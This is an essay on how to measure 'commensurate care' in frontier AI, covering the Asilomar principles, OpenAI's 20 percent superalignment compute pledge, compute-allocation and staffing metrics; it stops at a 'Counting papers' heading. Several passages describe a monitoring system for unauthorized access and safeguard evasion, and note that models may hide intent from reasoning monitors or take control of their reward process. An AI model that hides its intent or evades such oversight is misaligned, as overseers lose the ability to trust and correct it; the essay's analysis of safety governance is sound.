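# What would count as commensurate care in developing frontier AI

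## Where the phrase comes from and what a yardstick has to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Only a few companies do that work at full scale, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders think the technology could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). People who believe AI could end in catastrophe tend to agree that developers should take commensurate care, which means effort and caution matched to how much a technology could change or destroy. The phrase has circulated in AI since 2017, but it has never had a unit for measuring that care.

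A yardstick here is a rule for judging whether care is sufficient. Several candidate yardsticks measure compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Others measure safety work, which covers research, testing, monitoring and security meant to prevent harm from AI. People disagree about what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do damage and also easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as either safety work or product development. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1-in-100 chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million.

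### The Asilomar principles

The wording comes from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organized it. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names about 160 participants. They included Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI (Amodei now runs Anthropic), and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Elon Musk attended and was one of the sponsors.

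The institute's staff had compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI, condensed it into draft principles, and revised those after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups argued over the drafts, sometimes producing several rival versions of one principle, and then everyone voted. According to Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90 percent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. The list has since gathered 5,720 signatures. Signatories include Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018, though Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles create no enforceable rules.

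The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) uses the word "commensurate" in two of its 23 principles. Principle 20, "Importance", states that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". Principle 21, "Risks", requires that AI risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones, be met with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

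These are different rules, though they sound alike. Principle 20 scales care to the size of the possible change, while principle 21 scales it to expected loss, on the natural reading of "expected impact" (the drafters may have meant only "anticipated"). Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people and another has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 10,000. Each has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so anyone following principle 21 would put the same effort into both, but anyone following principle 20 would give more care to the first because the possible change is a hundred times larger.

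The rules also require different levels of care when safety research succeeds. If engineers make a disaster ten times less likely, the expected loss falls tenfold, and the effort due under principle 21 falls with it. The care due under principle 20 stays the same because the possible change is still as large. Principle 20 also covers changes that are not losses. A technology that cured most diseases and replaced most jobs would be a profound change even if nothing went wrong.

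Neither principle gives a quantity, and some of the researchers who discussed principle 20 at the time read it very differently. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thought it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. On that view no amount of care is too much, so the word "commensurate" adds little. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, said that the principle would fit any society-changing technology, from the steam engine to social media, and that people had failed to plan well for several of them.

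Biologists had used the word "commensurate" far more exactly at the same site 42 years earlier. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that for whatever scale of risks people agreed on, "there should be a commensurate scale of containment". They then set out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed lab coats and a ban on eating and drinking. Low-risk work added safety cabinets for procedures likely to throw droplets into the air. Moderate-risk work added gloves and negative air pressure, and high-risk work required air locks, showers on the way out and cabinets whose exhaust air was incinerated. The biologists sorted types of experiment into these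 levels and said that some, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. The AI principles have no comparable list that would show a laboratory which precautions its work requires.

### Who did the drafting

Critics of the 2017 meeting object to its guest list as well as its vagueness. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that an invitation-only event let the people who build and fund AI set the terms of discussion for everyone else. They say the process strengthened industry's control over AI governance and shut out the public. They also think it promoted longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future, and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

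Blue and Hogan get some of the facts wrong. They say over 1,000 people attended, and they list Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the AI industry, among those conspicuously absent, whereas Conn names her as a participant. They are still right in their main criticism, that executives and funders with a stake in AI were in the room and no one had asked the public. They also note that Paul Berg, who led the 1975 effort, warned that it would be too late for this kind of scientific leadership once corporate scientists dominated a field. By 2017 companies already employed many of the leading AI researchers.

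The 1975 precedent is less of a triumph for self-regulation than its reputation suggests. According to historians writing in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing the same evening that federal guidelines based on the biologists' proposals came out in June 1976. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban on the research. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Outsiders did not let the scientists alone decide how much care was enough, and one thing they wanted was someone to check. Cambridge went on to become a center of the biotechnology industry.

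### The 2023 pause letter

Principle 20 returned to prominence on March 22, 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) quoted it in full and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, and a year later *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number of signatories above 30,000.

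The signatories gave no figure for how much planning would have been enough, so it is hard to show that they were right or wrong. They did propose that developers build a powerful system only with well-justified confidence that its risks are manageable, and that this confidence "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". This test is closer to principle 20 than to principle 21, since it scales with the size of the effects. It also changes the developer's obligation from making an effort to providing proof. The safety rules written during the pause were to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law that engineers would still have to turn into something they could test.

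Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Fortune reported. The complaint has some merit, but OpenAI's own position had the same gap. The letter quoted an OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories said that point had come. OpenAI had named no condition for determining whether it had.

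The complaint continued after the letter. A 2024 paper in *Science* called society's response to AI incommensurate with what might be coming, and in a 2026 letter the Office of Senator Sanders told AI companies that they were "still racing ahead".

### Three kinds of yardstick

Imagine a town that has ordered a bridge and wants to know whether the builder is being careful enough. It could ask what the builder spends on safety, and insist that, say, 5 percent of the budget go to inspection and testing. It could ask how the builder works. Does the design follow the engineering code? Has a second firm checked the calculations? Has anyone parked loaded trucks on the finished span and measured how far it bends? Or the town could ignore all that and set a limit on the result: the chance of collapse in any year must stay below one in a million. (The figures are only for illustration.)

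The 5 percent rule is an input measure, a yardstick that counts what a developer puts into safety, such as money, staff or computing power. It is easy to state and fairly easy to audit, but spending is a poor guide to safety because a developer can spend the full 5 percent on minor risks and neglect serious ones.

Questions about codes and checks belong to yardsticks of process and evidence. In some industries, engineers grade these by the consequences of failure. A part whose failure would kill people must meet a higher assurance level than one whose failure would be a nuisance, which means more rigorous engineering and more evidence. Another form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The 1975 containment levels are also an example. Process rules usually distill past failures, so they work well for bridges but give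 less protection against kinds of failure nobody has seen.

The one-in-a-million limit is a risk criterion, a stated limit on the probability or expected size of harm. It limits the harm the town cares about and leaves the builder free to find the cheapest way to meet it. But engineers can't observe a one-in-a-million chance by looking at a bridge. They have to infer it from models of steel and wind and from the record of many similar bridges, and the town has to decide whether to trust the inference. In practice, a risk criterion needs process and evidence behind it. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not, and there is no long record of similar systems.

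### Five questions for every yardstick

1. Can an outsider measure it? Most of the relevant facts about a frontier developer sit inside the company: how it divides its compute, who works on what, what its tests found. If only the company can read the yardstick, everyone else has to take its word. The 2023 signatories wanted any pause to be "public and verifiable", and "trust but verify" was the stated ethos of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for regulating frontier AI in the state. Measurement by outsiders also goes some way to meeting Blue and Hogan's objection, though not all the way, since somebody still has to choose the yardstick.

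2. Does it track risk? The care required should rise when the danger rises and ease off when it falls. Berg and colleagues wanted containment to match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They asked for stricter measures in large-scale experiments than in small ones, and expected to revise their categories up or down with experience. A fixed percentage does this badly. It grows when the company's budget grows, which may be a rough proxy for danger, but it is the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one of equal cost.

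3. Can it be gamed? Once money or permission depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number by whatever route is cheapest. With an input measure that means relabeling ordinary product work as safety work. Process rules invite paperwork, and a risk criterion invites optimistic assumptions in the model that produces the estimate. Graded rules can also shift the argument without ending it. In gene technology, as *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* recounts, sorting experiments into risk categories sometimes moved the conflict to what counted as proportionate, and later to what was affordable or convenient.

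4. Does it work when probabilities are unknown? Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and informed estimates of its probability run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then anywhere from 100,000 lives to 100, and a rule that ties effort to expected loss gives answers a thousandfold apart. The biologists of 1975 faced the same ignorance and said that their first estimates would be "intuitive". Their way round it was to begin with stricter protection than they might later need and to loosen it as they learned. Yampolskiy, quoted by Future of Life Institute, would go further and borrow the habit of cryptographers, who plan for the worst case: assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and prepare for that. The computer scientist Dan Weld worried, in the same collection of comments, that talk of superhuman AI distracts from likelier problems such as job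 losses. Planning for the worst case removes the need for a probability, but it can't tell anyone how to divide effort between a remote catastrophe and a probable harm.

5. Can one company meet it while its rivals do not? Care costs time and money, and a developer that slows down alone may simply hand the lead to a less careful one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The Asilomar drafters saw the problem, and principle 5 asks developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. By July 2026 it had become the industry's own complaint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among leading developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no laboratory could brake alone. More than 1,200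 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. Amodei was one of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. How much this matters depends on the yardstick. A company could probably spend a few percent more on safety and stay in the race, whereas stopping work until it has proof of safety could cost it its place.

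## A fixed share of computing power: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team would work on. This is about the simplest yardstick a developer could choose, because it is one number, stated in advance, in a unit that every AI company already counts. Less than thirteen months later the team no longer existed, and OpenAI was telling senators that it was keeping the pledge, although people close to the team said it never had.

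### The promise

OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no solution for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting AI much smarter than people to follow human intent. Its existing methods relied on human supervision, and people would not be able to supervise something so much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a team that aimed to solve the problem in four years. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, test it, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The researchers would also train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them.

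OpenAI said it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". "Secured to date" fixes the amount as of July 2023, so compute acquired later doesn't count. (It is less clear whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.) "Over the next four years" sets a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule. It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. The pledge quoted above assigns it to a problem, and OpenAI added that it expected many teams to contribute. But at the top of the same announcement, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20 percent to "this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team.

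Public discussion soon left out the qualifications. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023), and anyone who read only the tweet would have thought he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

### The refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, gave the first detailed account of what the team received. It drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI divides its compute in a budget that it reassesses every quarter. Between budgets, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, which is extra time on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The sources said that the team's regular budget never came close to 20 percent and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice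 president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the revolt, so the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over chips.

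A fixed share is supposed to make those arguments unnecessary. OpenAI made its promise in public, but its executives still divided the chips each quarter, and the Superalignment team had to ask for GPUs like other groups.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that OpenAI described this as folding the researchers into its broader research arm. There is a reasonable case for having safety researchers work alongside the people who build the models, but the change removed the only group whose chip allocation anyone could have compared with the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike that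 safety work needed to "match the stakes of each new model". That standard is very close to principle 20 of the Asilomar list and, like that principle, doesn't include a number.

Most of Kahn's evidence comes from anonymous sources, who feared for their jobs or for equity that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from critics. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never used it. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, later supported part of the account on the record, telling a Senate hearing that the team's leaders resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". The first figure appeared in 2026, when The New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so the oldest 2 percent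 of a company's chips may provide much less than 2 percent of its computing power.

### The reply to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five US senators sent Altman a letter asking whether OpenAI would keep its promise to put a fifth of its computing resources into "research on AI safety", and if not, what share such research was getting (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Like Leike's tweet, the question left out "secured to date". It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much larger category.

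OpenAI replied on July 31 that it was upholding the commitment and had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts company-wide, as NDTV reported. He left out the 2023 cutoff too.

OpenAI's argument about the team is reasonable, since it said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. Its case for counting safety efforts in general is weaker, because the original announcement described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met a good part of its pledge by relabeling work it would have done anyway. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to find out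 whether it did.

No one can prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years it covers do not end until July 2027.

### Twenty percent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. These interpretations would give the team very different amounts of compute, and the differences grow as the company adds chips.

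Suppose, for illustration, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could provide 100 units of compute a year, and that its total compute then tripled every year. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total compute that alignment would get each year under each reading of the pledge.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute (units) | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
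|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, alignment gets 2 percent of the compute that the company uses over the four years. To keep alignment at a fifth of the compute in use, OpenAI would have had to provide 540 units in the fourth year instead of 20. Someone who heard only "20 percent of compute" could therefore have expected 27 times as much compute for alignment that year as someone who read the full sentence. These figures depend on the growth rate. If compute only doubled each year, the first reading would give alignment 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 percent over the four years. But the share falls whenever the company's compute grows, and compute at a frontier company grows fast.

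The pledge covers a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 stock of compute, so the share given to alignment shrinks as the total grows. This is a serious flaw in the pledge as a measure of care. More compute generally produces more capable models, which can do more damage, so alignment's share should probably hold steady or rise.

The third reading, in which nearly all the compute comes at the end, has some logic, though it looks like a dodge. The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated researcher first and scale it up afterward, so it would have needed most of its chips late. If The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent is a share of the 2023 stock, it falls well short of the first two readings and fits the third almost exactly. So in May 2024 nobody could have told from the numbers alone whether OpenAI was following a back-loaded schedule or ignoring its promise. The refused requests are better evidence,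 and a company holding chips back for a later stage would have had little reason to break up the team carrying out the plan.

### The monitoring bill of 2026

Three years later, OpenAI published a 20 percent figure that measured something different. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also announced a pause in some of its training, the company estimated that its new monitoring system used compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it. A lot of inference happens inside the company during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts.

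The system monitors models while they work, in stages to save compute. Small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When a detector picks up something suspicious, it passes the case to an automated investigator, and harder cases go to more powerful investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a problem. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By October the company had four automated layers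 ahead of the human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

In August OpenAI required this monitoring of models at or above the level of one it calls Sol, during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, such as the ability to run code. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

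The 2026 figure follows from a safety requirement. OpenAI decided what it had to watch, built a system to watch it, and then found that the system added about a fifth to the cost of the inference it covered. In 2023, the company chose the 20 percent figure before its researchers knew how they would use the compute.

A 20 percent monitoring overhead behaves differently from a fixed 20 percent share of computing power. If engineers make the detectors twice as efficient, the overhead drops to 10 percent and the models are monitored as closely as before. Under a fixed share, a company whose safety work came to need less computing power would have to find other safety work for the chips or appear to be neglecting safety. The computing power used for monitoring also grows automatically as the company runs more of the models it has to monitor, whereas the Superalignment team had to ask for every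 increase. An auditor can also check a monitoring requirement more easily than a budget, because the auditor only has to establish whether monitoring was switched on during a training run.

The 20 percent refers only to monitored inference, and OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute that is, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. For illustration, if monitored inference took up a tenth of the company's compute, the overhead would equal 2 percent of the total, and if it took up half, 10 percent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the overhead as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". That would be wrong even for a cluster that ran nothing but monitored inference, because adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of work makes 120, and 20 is a sixth of that.

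Spending computing power on monitoring also doesn't show that the monitoring works. Part of the system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. The Next Web also cites earlier OpenAI research, which found that the technique can lead a model to hide its intent. And if a requirement determines how much computing power goes to monitoring, that amount is adequate only if the requirement is. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's overhead was presumably lower because it did not monitor all of its training runs that used tools.

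### Whether a share of compute can measure care

Compute has several advantages as a measure of care. It is scarce, so a company that uses chips for safety experiments gives up the chance to train its next product on them at the same time. It is easy to count, since companies already log how many hours their chips run and for whom. It is also harder to fake than a mission statement or a job title. And a company can set a percentage without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

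Secrecy was the most obvious problem with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and it looks fixable. In September 2026 its rival Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a breakdown of how Anthropic allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's own estimate and covers only one week, but Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like this one. OpenAI offered no comparable outside monitoring with its pledge.

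Anthropic's 6 percent isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 20 percent, because Anthropic's figure was a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used two-thirds of all Anthropic's compute, for example, the same safety work would be 4 percent of the total.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is probably the most developed proposal for standardizing such figures. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures. In the fuller version on the project's site (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company keeps a database of its workloads, recording the chip-hours each one used and details such as the type of chip, the user and the model. The company then weights the hours by type of chip, which would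 deal with the problem of a safety team stuck on old hardware. It also sorts the workloads into research that advances capabilities and everything else.

Larsen and Dean would then limit capabilities research, with a suggested cap of 15 percent from January 2027. OpenAI's pledge set a minimum for safety work, which a company could meet by padding its safety budget with useless projects. Padding would not help a company meet a cap on capabilities research, because the cap counts only what it devotes to making models more powerful. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

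Definitions would still be disputed under a cap, because a company would be tempted to label its capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not stand up to a company determined to cheat, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to enforce a cap on the largest category, but it is much less useful for checking a small one. In their own example of a disclosure, research that doesn't advance capabilities gets 4 percent of the compute. If the error is a share of total compute, it is larger than the share an auditor of safety research would want to measure.

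Some work is both safety and capability research. The Superalignment team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and such a system could probably do other AI research as well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, which partly supports OpenAI's decision to name a number early. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, in which case the compute set aside for safety may bring the danger closer.

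In the baseline version of Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well, under the best rule Gan tested, lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. If that is roughly right, a laboratory could greatly reduce the risk without slowing its research, and a pledge that delivered most of its compute in the fourth year would have delivered it later than it should have.

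These numbers depend on an assumption about how fast safety compute produces knowledge that reduces risk. For real laboratories that rate is very uncertain, and nobody can determine it by counting chips. The Superalignment team could certainly have used more compute than it got, since the shortage held up its projects. But whether 25 people could have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips would have depended at least as much on their ideas as on their hardware.

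## A third of research budgets, and counts of what companies spend

In October 2023, a preprint of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on every major tech company and every public funder of AI research to put at least a third of its AI research and development (R&D) budget into safety and ethical use. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its existing compute to alignment. The paper, which also called society's response to AI incommensurate, was published in *Science* the following May. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models, along with Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

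A fixed share of the budget grows with the budget, unlike the fixed stock of chips that OpenAI pledged. It is hard to find out whether anyone sets aside such a share, because companies have mostly declined to give numbers. Outsiders have instead counted what they can see, such as staff and published papers.

### Why a third?

Bengio and colleagues justify the figure in half a sentence, calling for a third "given the stakes" and describing it as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". High stakes would justify a quarter or a half just as well. The comparison with capabilities is more specific, but its meaning depends on how a company spends the other two-thirds. If all of it goes to making its models more powerful, capabilities still get twice as much as safety. If capabilities also get a third and the rest goes to something else, such as building products, the real rule is a dollar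 for safety for every dollar spent on capabilities.

Unlike a bare fraction, parity has a rationale, which is that if the dangers grow with the capabilities, research on the dangers should keep up. Bengio and colleagues argue that it won't keep up by itself. A company can get a more capable model by training a bigger one with more compute, but this doesn't reliably reduce safety problems, and some kinds of unpredictable behavior get worse as models grow. Safety research also started from a very low base, an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. Bengio and colleagues thought that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, which is a reason to prefer a figure that is too high over one that is too low.

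Part of the money would pay for research on making AI reliably safe. This includes overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and working out what happens inside a model (interpretability). It also includes reducing bias and preparing for failures that researchers had so far only predicted or seen in the laboratory, such as a model taking control of the process that rewards it. The rest would help people govern AI or limit the damage when safety measures fail. It would pay for tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities and is inclined to use them, better estimates of risk to society, and defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats.

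This list is so broad that a company could meet the target by spending heavily on reducing bias in its chatbot, while doing very little about the risk of losing control of its models.

Hinton later called for AI companies to give safety research "like a third" of their computing power, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Taken literally, this is a much bigger demand than a third of research budgets, because a company's chips serve customers as well as researchers. If research uses two-thirds of the chips, a third of the total is half of all research computing. If research uses only a third, safety would take all of it. Hinton was presumably speaking loosely, but a regulator enforcing the rule would have to choose between a third of all computing power and a third of research computing.

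### What a third would cost

A third of the research budget is easiest to calculate for OpenAI. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts, and *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, puts R&D spending at $7.81 billion in 2024. For 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* gives about $19 billion, and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) gives $19.18 billion. A third would have been about $2.6 billion in 2024 and $6.4 billion in 2025.

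OpenAI could have moved a third of its 2025 R&D budget, about $6 billion, to safety and still expanded its other research. The remaining $12.8 billion is over 60 percent more than its entire R&D spending in 2024. If a company's budget kept growing as fast as OpenAI's did from 2024 to 2025, the two-thirds left after such a move would grow to the size of the original budget in five to six months. The delay would be shorter in practice, since some of the money already goes to safety. A company could still lose its lead in a few months, and that is probably a more serious obstacle than the money.

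Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, drew on the amended filing for its profile *Anthropic*, which reports $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. A third of that would be about $6.3 billion, but this is not a third of the research budget, because the $18.8 billion includes the cost of serving customers and presumably leaves out researchers' salaries.

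Anthropic could afford to spend more. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its legal form also gives it some room to do so because, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI systems to improve AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to shift a third of its research budget on its own.

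### Counting staff

CBS News asked the laboratories named in its story on Hinton how much of their compute went to safety research. All of them said safety was important, but none gave a number. Anthropic has since published an estimate that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week in July 2026, less than a fifth of what a one-third rule would require.

The best-known count of safety staff is a "rough estimate" by Olson (2026) in a Bloomberg column. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* concluded that the people responsible for safety at the companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports that about 373 people work full-time on safety, or 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company).

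The average hides large differences between companies. Mentat notes that xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff when OpenAI had roughly 200. It also criticizes the count for leaving "safety" undefined, even though alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, moderating abuse and writing policy are different jobs.

The 11,000 is also a problem because it covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, while Bengio and colleagues were talking about research. If half the employees worked in research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up 6.8 percent of research staff. The total also goes out of date quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by the end of September, nearly half as many as the four companies together had in March.

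None of these corrections brings the share close to a third. A third of the 5,500 people in research would be more than 1,800, about five times as many as Olson counted. Her definition would have to undercount safety workers by a factor of about five to change the conclusion, though definitions of safety work can differ by that much.

For its regular report card on AI developers, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers, counting each person once. Five companies returned the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, 20 to 30. OpenAI listed seven areas of work without giving staff numbers for any of them. Anthropic answered that it had "multiple teams", in keeping with its origin as a safety research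 laboratory. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Z.ai was again the only company to give a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without staffing figures, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank. xAI didn't return the survey, and the institute recommended that it "build a substantial safety team".

A list of teams doesn't show how many people work on safety, because a team can lose half its members and keep its name. Something similar happened at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) had left by August 2024.

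Z.ai deserves some credit for answering, but its answers also show how hard it is to compare such numbers over time. Its figure went from "20~30" in December to "10+" in July, which looks like a cut. In December, however, Z.ai had included its post-training team, the people who turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In July it listed only a "Safety Center", which works on immediate product safety such as filters and preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. The safety staff may have shrunk or grown or stayed the same. ("10+" could also mean 25.)

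### Counting papers

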